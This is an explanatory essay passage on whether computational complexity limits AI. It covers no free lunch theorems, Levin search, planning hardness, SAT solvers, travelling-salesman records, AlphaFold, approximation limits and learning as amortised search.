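Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, each have the value 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. The goal is to find a 1. Method P always tries A, B and C in that order. Method Q tries C first, then A if C was 1 or B if C was 0, and finally the remaining candidate.

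| Values of A, B, C | P sees | Q sees | Tries until P finds a 1 | Tries until Q finds a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 000 | 000 | Never | Never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 001 | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 010 | 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 011 | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 001 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 101 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 110 | 011 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 111 | 111 | 1 | 1 |

Across the eight problems, each method produces each of the eight possible sequences of values exactly once, so both need 11 tries in total for the seven problems that have a 1. Q needs fewer tries on two problems and more, by the same margins, on two others. It can't do better overall because, whatever values it has already found, half of the problems that remain possible have a 0 at the next candidate and half have a 1.

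The theorem covers only methods that learn about a problem by evaluating complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude branch and bound, which discards groups of candidates after examining partial solutions. The 1962 algorithm for delivery rounds also falls outside the theorem, because it compares partial rounds. Wolpert and Macready count only evaluations of different candidates, so the time a method takes to choose each candidate does not affect its score.

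The theorem also does not imply that search takes exponential time. Search becomes slow only when acceptable candidates are rare. Suppose the values run from 1 to 100. Averaged over all problems, each new candidate has a one in a hundred chance of having the value 100, so any method will find one after about a hundred tries, whether there are a thousand candidates or 2^1000.

The average over all problems is also a poor description of the world. If each of a hundred candidates has the value 0 or 1, there are 2^100 possible problems, but fewer than one in 500,000 of these can be described in 80 bits or less. Nearly all the rest are lists of values with hardly any pattern. A delivery round of forty places, by contrast, has about 2 × 10^46 possible orders, yet 780 distances determine the length of every one, and exchanging two stops usually changes the total only slightly.

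According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when every problem in a set is equally likely, all methods tie on average performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that any reassignment of a problem's values among its candidates gives a problem that is also in the set. In the three-candidate example, only 15 of the 255 possible non-empty sets of problems have this property. With ten candidates, only 2,047 of about 10^308 do. Delivery rounds don't have it, because shuffling the lengths among the orders would destroy the similarity between neighbouring rounds. The tie also depends on the problems being finite. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), no such theorem holds for functions on the real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases.

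In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert points out that methods also tie when one averages over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to problems, so it isn't enough to reply that some problems are more likely than others. A method does better than chance only if the choices built into it fit the problems it meets. If the world contained only the problems 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, Q would always succeed on its first try because it starts with C, but somebody would have had a reason to make it start there.

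A preference for simple patterns might suit a great many domains. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) does not dispute this, but raises the question of what simplicity is measured against. A rule that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another.

### Running every program at once

Leonid Levin had already described a general method with such a preference in 1973, in the paper that introduced his version of NP-completeness. The method applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check.

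Marcus Hutter explains the idea in *Algorithmic Information Theory* by starting with two algorithms. If nobody knows which will be faster, a computer can run both side by side and stop when either finds a solution. This takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. Levin's search does the same with all possible programs, but gives shorter programs more time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that works in rounds:

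1. In round i, take every program shorter than i bits.
2. Run each of them for 2^(i − l) steps, where l is its length in bits.
3. Check anything the programs produce, and stop if it is a correct solution.
4. Otherwise start the next round, in which every program gets twice as long.

The programs are in a code where none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total for round i to at most 2^i steps. Suppose a program of 10 bits solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets 1,024 steps in round 20. By the end of that round the search has taken at most 2.1 million steps, or about 2,100 times as many as the program itself. In general, a program of l bits makes the search slower by a factor of about 2^l. (*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives 2^(l+1).)

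This factor does not depend on the size of the instance. If the best program takes n² steps, Levin's search takes a constant times n². If every program takes exponential time, so does the search. Generality therefore need not change the growth rate, provided a quick check exists. Given a proof checker that accepts new definitions, Levin's search would find proofs of the pigeonhole principle in polynomial time, because a short program can write out Cook's proof for any n. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to 3SAT instances in polynomial time whenever they exist, even though nobody knows which program inside it finds them.

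The difficulty is the constant. The table shows how long the search could take if the right program runs in a microsecond on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the program | Slowdown (2^length) | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^6 | 1 second |
| 50 bits | 10^15 | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 10^2408 | About 10^2395 years |

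A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, and most useful programs are far longer. The search time also depends on the programming language, since a program that is 30 bits longer in another language takes a billion times as long to find.

Hutter later found a method that reduces the slowdown to a factor of 1 + ε, for any ε above zero. It searches for proofs that a program is both correct and fast, so it doesn't need to check each solution separately. But according to *The New AI*, the proof search adds a constant amount of time for each class of problems, and this constant may again be huge.

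Experience can reduce the constant by making useful programs shorter. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of five routines of 20 bits each. If a library from earlier tasks contains 16 routines, including these five, 4 bits are enough to name each one. The program then takes 20 bits, and the slowdown falls from about 10^30 to about 10^6. A library of a million routines would save nothing, because each name would take 20 bits, as many as the routine itself. The saving depends on a small library happening to contain the right routines, as one would expect from the no free lunch theorem.

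Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* is built on this principle and can reuse programs it found for earlier tasks. After practising on a simple language of symbol strings, it found a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with up to 30 discs. The length of the solution still grows exponentially with the number of discs, but the program that generates it is short.

### Experience as time saved

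Ray Solomonoff recognised in the 1980s that experience could shorten Levin's search. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, applied this idea to language models that reason step by step. They argue that a program that can check its answers could be accurate without learning anything, by trying every possible answer until one passes, but that learning saves it time.

Measuring time is awkward for a system that makes random choices, because a lucky run can look very fast. Suppose a program is looking for an n-bit password. It can try all 2^n possibilities, or guess the first k bits and try all 2^(n−k) ways to complete them. The second method is faster when it succeeds, but it succeeds with probability only 2^(−k). Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a successful run by its probability, which gives 2^n for both methods. They call the smallest such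 ratio the *proper time*.

Their main theorem is that training data divide this time by 2^I, where I is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. In the library example I is 80, so the search becomes about 10^24 times faster. Sunehag (2026) gives an example with the same arithmetic in *From Grind to Grasp*. A program looks for one string of n bits, and every correct bit of advice halves the number of strings it must test. Sunehag notes that these counts apply to one fixed procedure, and that another method might be faster without any advice.

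Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the theorem follows easily from their definitions. It is harder to establish how many bits the data can supply. If the process that generates the tasks has a description of 1,000 bits, past tasks can't save more than 1,000 bits on the next one, because the process is all there is to learn from them. This limit is low if the real world has a short description. Achille and Soatto assume that it doesn't, and rely on Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity in human writing. According to this law, the information that two consecutive passages of n tokens (words or parts of words) share grows as n^β, with β about 0.8.

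From a generalised form of the law they derive that, after training on n tokens, the logarithm of the speed-up for a solution of T tokens is

T^β − βT / n^(1−β).

For a solution of 10,000 tokens, the first term is about 1,585 bits. The second term is the part of that saving lost because training data is limited. Under Achille and Soatto's formula, the second term becomes negligible only if the data grows as T^(1/(1−β)), which is T^5 when β is 0.8. They instead give T^1.25, and conclude that about 100,000 training tokens are enough for solutions of 10,000 tokens. They repeat this in the journal version of March 2026. But with 100,000 tokens, the second term is 800 bits, so about half of the possible saving is lost. Each bit is a factor of two, so the search would take about 10^241 times as long as it would with unlimited data. They do say their estimate is too low for training from scratch,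 but for other reasons.

A more important limitation for the old argument is that T^β grows more slowly than T. Achille and Soatto illustrate their law with a text made up of true-or-false facts. Each entry gives the number and value of a randomly chosen fact. A reader who has memorised the values no longer has to guess them, but still can't predict which fact comes next. If each choice of fact takes only one bit, a text of 10,000 entries still needs 10,000 bits after training has saved 1,585. The search is far faster, but its time still grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

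Learning can remove the exponential growth only if it also determines what to do next. Someone who knows long division has no choices to make at each step, so a longer problem takes more steps but no search. The formula describes solutions that resemble a continuation of ordinary text, so it doesn't cover cases like this. Whether a new task is more like long division or more like continuing ordinary text probably matters more than the exact value of β. The theorem also leaves out the computation needed to extract the useful bits from the data, and that extraction may itself be intractable.

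Achille and Soatto admit that requiring a reliable checker makes their theory narrow. Most real tasks also involve learning what counts as a good answer. A doctor, for example, can't try every treatment on a patient until one works.

When many runs lead to a correct answer, Achille and Soatto use a measure that combines the runs' probabilities. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, objects that extremely rare, lucky runs can determine the measure's value, so estimating it may take exponentially many samples. Pass instead uses the median over random runs, and tested this approach on twelve school-level mathematics problems. A small language model attempted each problem 64 times with the first step of a correct solution and 64 times without it. The step had a clearly positive value for only six problems. In five of those six, it made the right answer less likely if the model had to reply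 at once, but let the model reach the answer with less reasoning. The results show that a correct hint isn't always worth the number of bits it contains, but twelve problems and one small model are not enough to establish how often this happens.

### The price of finding structure

Soatto also took part in an experiment that measured the cost of generality directly. *Agentic Computational Algebra* (Anderson, Trager and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to solve systems of polynomial equations. The first was msolve, a general program that is guaranteed to find every solution but can take very long. The second was an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5, which could use msolve and other algebra software but had to discover any special structure in the equations itself. The third was a program that was given the structure in advance.

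The researchers built 108 systems of polynomial equations that were much simpler than they looked. In one case, the agent reduced three equations of degree 171 to three of degree 3. With a limit of ten minutes per system, msolve solved 60, the agent solved 103 and the informed program solved all 108. In one family, the equations conceal a matrix problem with a single unknown. The median times for that family show how each method's running time changed with the size of the system.

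| Size of the matrix | General solver | AI agent | Program given the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 s | 145 s | 0.06 s |
| 10 | 152 s | 139 s | 0.07 s |
| 11 | Over 600 s | 121 s | 0.08 s |

The general solver took 17 times longer when the matrix grew by one row and column. The agent needed about two minutes at every size, nearly all of it to find and apply the simplification. Here the overhead of generality looks like Levin's constant, except that it is two minutes instead of 10^16 years. This overhead still made the agent slower on most small systems. It was faster on only 12 of the 60 systems that both it and msolve solved.

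Three sizes are too few to establish a growth rate, and every system had a simplification to find. The agent was also less reliable on a family of systems with a hidden chain of simple equations. In that family, it solved all twelve systems with 12 unknowns but only 19 of the 24 with 16 or 20.

Anderson and colleagues then let the agent keep notes while it solved twenty related systems in a row. In one series, the notes reduced the total time from 170 minutes to 76. Msolve took 122 minutes and the informed program took 5. The agent found a partial simplification while solving the first few systems and kept using it without looking for the full one.

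When they asked for a reusable program instead, the agent did better than the people who had designed the test. Its programs averaged 3.6 seconds per system, against 19.5 for the informed program. Writing and testing each program took 11.4 hours on average, so the program would save time overall only for someone with more than about 2,600 such systems to solve.

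## Are realistic problems the hard ones?

Anderson and colleagues deliberately hid a simplification in each of their test systems. The old argument assumes that such simplifications are less common in real problems. Its third premise is that realistic problems are large and belong to classes in which the computation required grows exponentially. Some theorems support this premise by showing that adding realistic features to a decision problem usually moves it into a harder class. Experience with delivery rounds, industrial formulas and proteins is mostly evidence against it.

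### Decisions with hidden information

The standard model of acting under uncertainty is the *Markov decision process*. It lists the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a solution is a policy that maximizes the expected total reward.

If the decision-maker always sees the current state, finding the best actions is easy. A program finds the best last action for each state, uses the results to find the best action one step earlier, and works back to the start. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, it makes 100,000 simple choices.

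A doctor, however, sees symptoms and test results but not the infection itself. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the decision-maker sees the state only partly, and NP-complete when the decision-maker has no observations.

A game based on 3SAT shows why. The game starts with a condition chosen at random from a 3SAT instance. The player then sets the variables one at a time, and wins if the chosen condition is met. The game has few states, because each state records only the chosen condition, how many variables the player has set and whether the condition is already met. An instance with 100 variables and 420 conditions gives about 85,000 states.

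A player who sees the chosen condition can win trivially by setting one of its three variables correctly. If the condition is hidden, the player can be certain of winning only with an assignment that meets all 420 conditions. Finding a perfect policy then means solving the 3SAT instance, and 3SAT is NP-hard.

If a coin now sets every second variable and the player sees each toss, a policy needs a response to every sequence of tosses. Fifty tosses have about 10^15 possible sequences. Deciding whether the player can be certain to win is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it with little memory by going through the sequences one after another, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

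Observations give the player more information, but they also increase the number of cases a planner must consider. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) counts the possible histories for an agent with two actions and two observations, and finds 64 after three steps and 1,048,576 after ten. The agent can summarise a history by a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each state of the world. But different histories can lead to different belief states, so summarising them need not reduce the number of cases.

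Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that there is most likely no way to compute the best actions quickly during use, even after unlimited computation beforehand.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that when plans have no deadline, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey by Craig Boutilier, Thomas Dean and Steve Hanks, this holds even for planners that observe nothing. The probabilities in a belief state can have ever more digits, which gives the process something like an unlimited memory.

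This result depends heavily on there being no deadline. Suppose a planner values each reward 10 per cent less for every step of delay. Rewards more than 100 steps away then count for less than a thirty-thousandth of their full value. The planner can ignore them and still come close to the best policy, although the remaining finite problem may take exponential time to solve.

### Several agents

Many real decisions involve a team whose members see different things. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied agents that share a goal but act on private observations. They proved that planning for even two such agents is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time, given exponentially long evidence. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm for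 this planning problem exists, even if P equals NP.

Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, where the task is to cover a square floor with patterned tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. A width written in twenty bits can give a floor of about 10^12 squares, so a short description can define an enormous puzzle. Bernstein and colleagues turned this puzzle into a test for two agents. Two squares are chosen at random, and each agent is told only one of them and names a tile for it. The agents are penalised if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct floor.

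An agent that knew both squares could name two tiles that fit. Two separate agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a tiling of the whole floor. Deciding whether they can be sure of avoiding the penalty is as hard as the puzzle.

Garrido-Merchán's figures show how much larger the planner's search can become. A single agent can choose the best action for each history separately. With two agents, one agent's best action depends on what the other would do after histories the first can't tell apart, so a straightforward search has to compare whole policies.

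| Steps | Histories of one agent | Policies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | About 2 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | About 10^103 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | About 10^105,217 |

Bernstein and colleagues concluded that these problems need more than exponential time in the worst case if NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time. That condition is unproved but widely believed.

Restrictions can make a team's problem much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* identifies classes of these problems with complexity ranging from NEXP down to P, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for two useful kinds of goal-directed task. It looks at teams in which no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. Two robots cleaning different buildings fit this description better than two robots carrying a table.

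### The curse of dimensionality

Even without hidden information, listing every state is often impossible. The state of a robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, a position and a speed for each joint. If a program distinguishes ten values of each variable, there are 10^12 states, and a computer that handles a billion states a second takes about 17 minutes to go through them once. Ten joints give 10^20 states, which would take over 3,000 years. Bellman called this the *curse of dimensionality* in the 1950s. Dynamic programming takes polynomial time in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

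The number of possible joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents in a team. In Garrido-Merchán's example, each agent has five possible actions, so two agents have 25 combinations, ten have 9,765,625 and twenty have about 9.5 × 10^13.

Part of the curse of dimensionality comes from listing the states. Jussi Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (2001) discusses describing them by variables and operators instead, as STRIPS does. This description is short, but Michael Littman proved in 1997 that a general version of probabilistic planning in this form is EXPTIME-complete. Any method therefore takes exponential time on some instances, even when the planner can observe the full state.

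A planner might avoid exponential cost by using *features*, numbers that summarise what matters about a situation. Features are common in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Suppose the planner is given d features, with a guarantee that the true long-term value of every action is a weighted sum of them, and can try any action in a simulator. It then has only d weights to find, however many states there are.

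Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that planning can be hard even when the optimal action values are a linear function of d features. For a task of H steps, every planner that reliably finds good actions needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) calls to the simulator in the worst case, where Ω leaves out constant factors. The number of calls therefore grows exponentially when the number of features and the length of the task both increase.

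Weisz and colleagues hide one good action among a great many. In a space with d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Each action has one of these directions as its features, so the planner learns almost nothing about the other actions by trying one. The good action is the same in every state. Any other action leads one level deeper into a tree, and the planner receives a random reward only at the last level. That reward depends very slightly on which action is the good one.

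The differences in value grow by a constant factor with each level towards the start, so a mistake on the first move loses a lot of value even though the evidence at the end is exponentially weak. The planner can try actions until it finds the right one, which takes a number of calls exponential in d, or repeat the final step until the noise averages out, which takes a number exponential in H.

With about 500 features, the construction in the proof has only about fifty actions, but it has 22,000 with 1,280 features and more than 10^21 with 6,400. The result also depends on what the features describe. Weisz and colleagues note that a polynomial number of calls is enough if weighted sums of the features give the values of actions under every policy, not just the best one.

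Artificial instances such as the 3SAT game and the tiled floor are enough to make these classes hard, as with the theorems on chess and Presburger arithmetic. Showing that realistic problems are hard would require finding the same difficulty in medical treatment and robot teams.

Engineers can also change the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a warehouse with lines or barcodes on the floor, so that the robots always know where they are. With these cheap markings, the robots don't have to solve a partially observable problem.

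### Formulas with millions of variables

Satisfiability solvers provide better evidence about realistic instances, because engineers have used them on real ones for decades. Chip designers, for example, translate the question "can this circuit ever give a wrong output?" into a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. A solution reveals a bug, and a proof that none exists means the circuit is correct in the respect they are checking. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also mentions uses in computer security and theorem proving, and planning problems with millions of variables and conditions.

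Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, developed in the 1990s. The solver guesses the value of a variable, works out what the conditions then force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it looks for the guesses responsible. Suppose a solver planning a rota has made fifty guesses and finds that two of them led to the contradiction: Ana works on Monday, and Ben works on Tuesday. It adds the condition that at least one of these is false and returns to an earlier guess. That condition excludes a quarter of all assignments for the rest of the search.

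The same programs can fail on random instances with a few hundred variables. In random 3SAT, chance picks the three variables in each condition and the values it states for them. A random assignment meets such a condition with probability 7/8, so with n variables and rn conditions the average number of solutions is

2^n × (7/8)^(rn).

Most large instances stop having solutions when r, the number of conditions per variable, passes about 4.27. The average number of solutions stays above one until r reaches about 5.19, because a few instances have huge numbers of solutions. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that their solver had to do the most work on instances near the 4.27 threshold. With fewer conditions a solution is usually easy to find, and with many more the solver tends to reach a contradiction sooner.

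The main difficulty near 4.27 is proving that no solution exists. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, which finds solutions to random instances with a million variables at a ratio of about 4.2 but can't prove that an instance has none. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved a theorem that applies to the standard solvers. They showed that large random instances with a fixed ratio above the threshold almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. As with the pigeonhole formulas, this result limits only resolution and leaves open whether some other method would be fast.

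So the number of variables is a poor predictor of how hard an instance is. Researchers looking for a better measure have focused mostly on three candidates.

In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman defined a backdoor as a set of variables such that, once their values are chosen, simple deduction can solve the rest of the problem. They found a logistics planning instance with 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Somebody who knew the backdoor would have to try at most 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. The smallest backdoors that Yannet Interian found in random 3SAT instances contained about 30 per cent of the variables or more. For 300 variables, that would mean at least 2^90 combinations.

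This is the most direct of the explanations, since it accounts for both the successes and the failures. But the location of the backdoor isn't part of the solver's input. There are about 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, and finding a smallest backdoor is hard in general. Solvers prioritize variables that recently took part in contradictions. This may lead them to useful variables, but nobody has proved that it does on industrial instances.

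**Treewidth** measures how far an instance's network is from being a tree, where the network has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that occur in the same condition. If the treewidth is w, a program can solve the instance in about 2^w steps per variable by working through the network piece by piece. A million variables with treewidth 20 would take about 10^12 steps, which is feasible. Treewidth is the only one of the three with a strong general guarantee. But estimates for industrial instances are often in the hundreds or higher, which makes 2^w far too many steps, so low treewidth explains only some of the successes.

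**Community structure.** The variables in industrial instances often form groups, like the modules of a chip, with many conditions within each group and few between groups. In 2014 Zack Newsham, Vijay Ganesh and colleagues found that a measure of this grouping predicted solving time better than the numbers of variables and conditions did. This was only a correlation, and in 2016 Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia constructed random instances with strong communities that still need exponentially long resolution proofs. Later work has looked at communities within communities, which may fit engineered systems better.

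None of the three lets an engineer reliably predict whether a solver will finish on a new formula. The record of successes is also somewhat selective, because people learn which formulations work and stop submitting the others. Some practical instances remain hard. For example, a standard solver can fail to verify that two different circuits for multiplying 32-bit numbers always agree, although algebraic methods can do it. Ciphers are harder still, because their designers set out to make them hard.

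### Tours that somebody has solved

The delivery round allows a more exact comparison between worst-case theory and practice. The largest tour anyone has solved exactly visits 85,900 points on a computer chip. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the computation to 2005 and 2006. The 1962 algorithm would have needed more than 10^25,000 steps to find this tour.

Concorde, the program that solved it, calculates a *lower bound*, here a length that no tour can be shorter than, and raises it until it equals the length of a known tour, rather than going through subsets of places. First, it gives every possible road a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the total length when each road's length is multiplied by its number. The numbers at each place must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each place once. Finding these numbers is a *linear program*, a type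 of problem that computers solve quickly.

Suppose there are six villages in two groups of three, with 1 km between villages in the same group and 10 km between groups. The shortest solution of the linear program is two separate triangles with a total length of 6 km. That isn't a tour, because the van never travels between the groups. Concorde adds the requirement that the numbers on roads between the groups total at least 2, and the minimum rises to 24 km. A tour of 24 km exists, so no tour is shorter. On large instances Concorde adds many thousands of requirements of several kinds. If the minimum is still below the length of the best tour found, it considers separately the tours that use a certain road and those that don't.

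The University of Waterloo also keeps records of tours that nobody has yet solved exactly:

| Places | Best tour known | Best lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,845 points on a chip | 48,092 | 48,083 | 0.02% |
| 33,708 places in Burma | 959,289 | 959,011 | 0.03% |
| 71,009 places in China | 4,566,506 | 4,565,452 | 0.02% |
| 1,904,711 places worldwide | 7,515,755,912 | 7,512,218,268 | 0.05% |

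The first row comes from the University of Waterloo's *PJH17845* and the next two from its *Status of National TSP Instances*. A chip with 17,845 points remains unsolved, although one with almost five times as many has been solved, so size again doesn't predict difficulty.

University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports that Yuichi Nagata found the best known world tour on 17 October 2025. It is about 7.5 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record from 2021. A lower bound from June 2007 shows that this tour is at most 3,538 km longer than the shortest possible one. The true difference may be smaller, or zero, if the bound is weak.

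University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* describes a tour of 81,998 stops in South Korea where, as in Sweden, finding the shortest tour took much less time than proving that it was the shortest. Keld Helsgaun sent a first result an hour after receiving the data. It was only 0.09 per cent too long, which would have been good enough for a delivery firm. The next day he had a tour of length 15,386,177, which the researchers proved optimal about two months later.

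### What AlphaFold solved

Protein folding is a good test of premise 3, because people cited it as a computational barrier before a computer overcame it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Ramez Naam, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, lists "some important scenarios of protein folding" among the exponentially difficult problems.

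The formal basis for this is a simplified model that the biophysicist Ken Dill proposed in 1985. It treats the chain as a string of beads on a grid, where each bead either avoids water or doesn't. The best fold has the most contacts between water-avoiding beads that aren't neighbours on the string. On a three-dimensional grid, each new bead can go in up to five places, so a string of 100 beads has about 10^68 shapes, minus those in which the string runs into itself. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional one.

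Researchers already had reason to doubt that this difficulty applied to real proteins. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. If each of 100 amino acids has three positions, there are 5 × 10^47 shapes, and a protein that went through ten trillion a second would need about 10^27 years. Many small proteins fold in less than a second, so they must follow some easier route, which need not end at the lowest possible energy. Some proteins can form clumps, like those seen in several brain diseases, that are more stable than their normal shape.

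In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 took part in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the protein chain was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

The NP-hardness proofs still stand for Dill's problem, which is to find the best shape for every possible string of beads. AlphaFold 2 instead predicts the shape of a natural protein, given its sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other species. When two amino acids touch, they often change together as proteins evolve, so the related sequences contain clues about the shape. The program had also trained on the structures that laboratories had determined over half a century.

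The predictions get worse when these clues are missing. DeepMind reported that accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about thirty related sequences. In 2021 it ran the program on nearly all human proteins and got confident predictions for 58 per cent of the amino acids. Many of the others are probably in stretches with no fixed shape, which no single structure could describe correctly. The program also doesn't show how a protein folds from a loose chain into its final form.

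Naam's statement was literally true, since he wrote only of some scenarios, but it doesn't imply that a computer can't predict how the proteins in our bodies fold. For this problem at least, there is a good reason why the realistic instances aren't the worst ones. Evolution has had to select sequences that fold reliably, because a protein that needed an exponential search to fold would be useless to a cell.

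### When "good enough" is also hard

Tours within 0.05 per cent of the optimum suggest that people could avoid exponential growth by accepting slightly worse solutions. For some problems, this is guaranteed to work. One is packing a suitcase when weight is the only limit, although *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* uses suitcase packing as an example of a hard everyday problem and warns that the work can grow exponentially as the standard for "good enough" rises. A program can round the value of each item to a coarse scale and find the lightest selection for each possible rounded total. To come within a fraction ε of the best value, it takes about n³/ε steps for n items, so halving the error only doubles the work.

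The post's exam timetable example is very different. The task is to use as few time slots as possible without giving any student two exams at once. In 2006 David Zuckerman proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest number of slots for n exams, for any fixed ε above zero. Giving every exam its own slot already comes within a factor of n, so in the worst case a fast program can guarantee little improvement on that.

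Delivery rounds can be on either side of this divide, depending on the distances. The tourist described earlier wants to visit all n towns using only direct roads. We can set the distance between two towns to 1 if a direct road joins them and to 1,000n if not. If the trip is possible, the shortest round has length n, and any round that uses a missing road is at least a thousand times as long. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 999 of the shortest round would therefore determine whether the trip is possible, which is NP-hard. The same argument works for any other constant factor.

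Such distances are unnatural, because a detour through a third town could be far shorter than the direct route. If no detour is ever shorter, a method that Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov found independently in the 1970s guarantees a round trip at most 50 per cent longer than the best. According to *Traveling Salesman Problem*, a reference article, nobody improved this guarantee for all distances of this kind until 2020, and then only by a tiny amount. Marek Karpinski, Michael Lampis and Richard Schmied proved that coming within about 0.8 per cent of the best (a factor of 123/122) is NP-hard. Nobody knows where the limit lies between 0.8 and 50 per cent. For places on a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee any fixed percentage, though the computation needed rises steeply as the percentage shrinks.

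Limits like these come from the *PCP theorem* of 1992. It gives a way to rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably notice if the proof is wrong. When researchers turn such a checker into a list of conditions, a false claim violates a sizeable share of them. It is therefore NP-hard even to distinguish lists whose conditions can all be met from lists where many must fail.

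Johan Håstad used this in 1997 to find the exact limit for 3SAT. If each condition names three different variables, random values meet 7/8 of the conditions on average. Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee meeting any fixed fraction of the conditions above 7/8, even on instances where some assignment meets them all.

Even approximate solutions can be hard to find when information is hidden. In the game where chance secretly picks a condition, a player's probability of winning is the share of conditions that the chosen values meet. A fast planner can guarantee a probability of 7/8, but not noticeably more. If the player must win twenty rounds to get any reward, with a new secret condition each round, a fast planner can guarantee only about (7/8)^20, or 7 per cent, even if a perfect policy exists that wins for certain. With enough rounds, the guarantee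 gets arbitrarily close to zero. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk, proves that for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible reward unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

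## Can learning replace search?

A planner with no worst-case guarantee may still do well on the problems it is given in practice, especially if it has already solved thousands of similar ones. A system that learns can reuse what it found in earlier searches, whereas the old argument for exponential cost assumes that every problem needs a new search.

### Paying for a search once

Suppose a search takes an hour for each problem, and training a program that answers in a second takes 10,000 hours of computation. After about 10,000 problems, the program has saved as much computation as its training took. Achille and Soatto describe this kind of learning as amortising computation. In accounting, amortising means spreading the price of a machine over the years it runs.

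Endgame tables for chess are a simple example of replacing search with stored results. A program starts from every checkmate with a few pieces on the board, works backwards and stores the result of each position it reaches. A computer can then play these endings perfectly by looking up the results. But the memory and the initial computation still grow exponentially with the number of pieces. The widely used Syzygy tables take up less than one gigabyte for up to five pieces, about 150 gigabytes for six and about 18,000 for seven.

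A neural network can generalise from positions instead of storing them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten the program Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Learning replaced most of the search, but not all of it.

Reusing the results of a search doesn't by itself change how fast the cost grows. If a task takes 2^n steps, spreading those steps over a million problems helps as much as using a computer a million times faster, which adds about 20 to the largest manageable n. To do better, a system has to learn a method that still works at sizes it has never searched, as long division works for numbers of any length.

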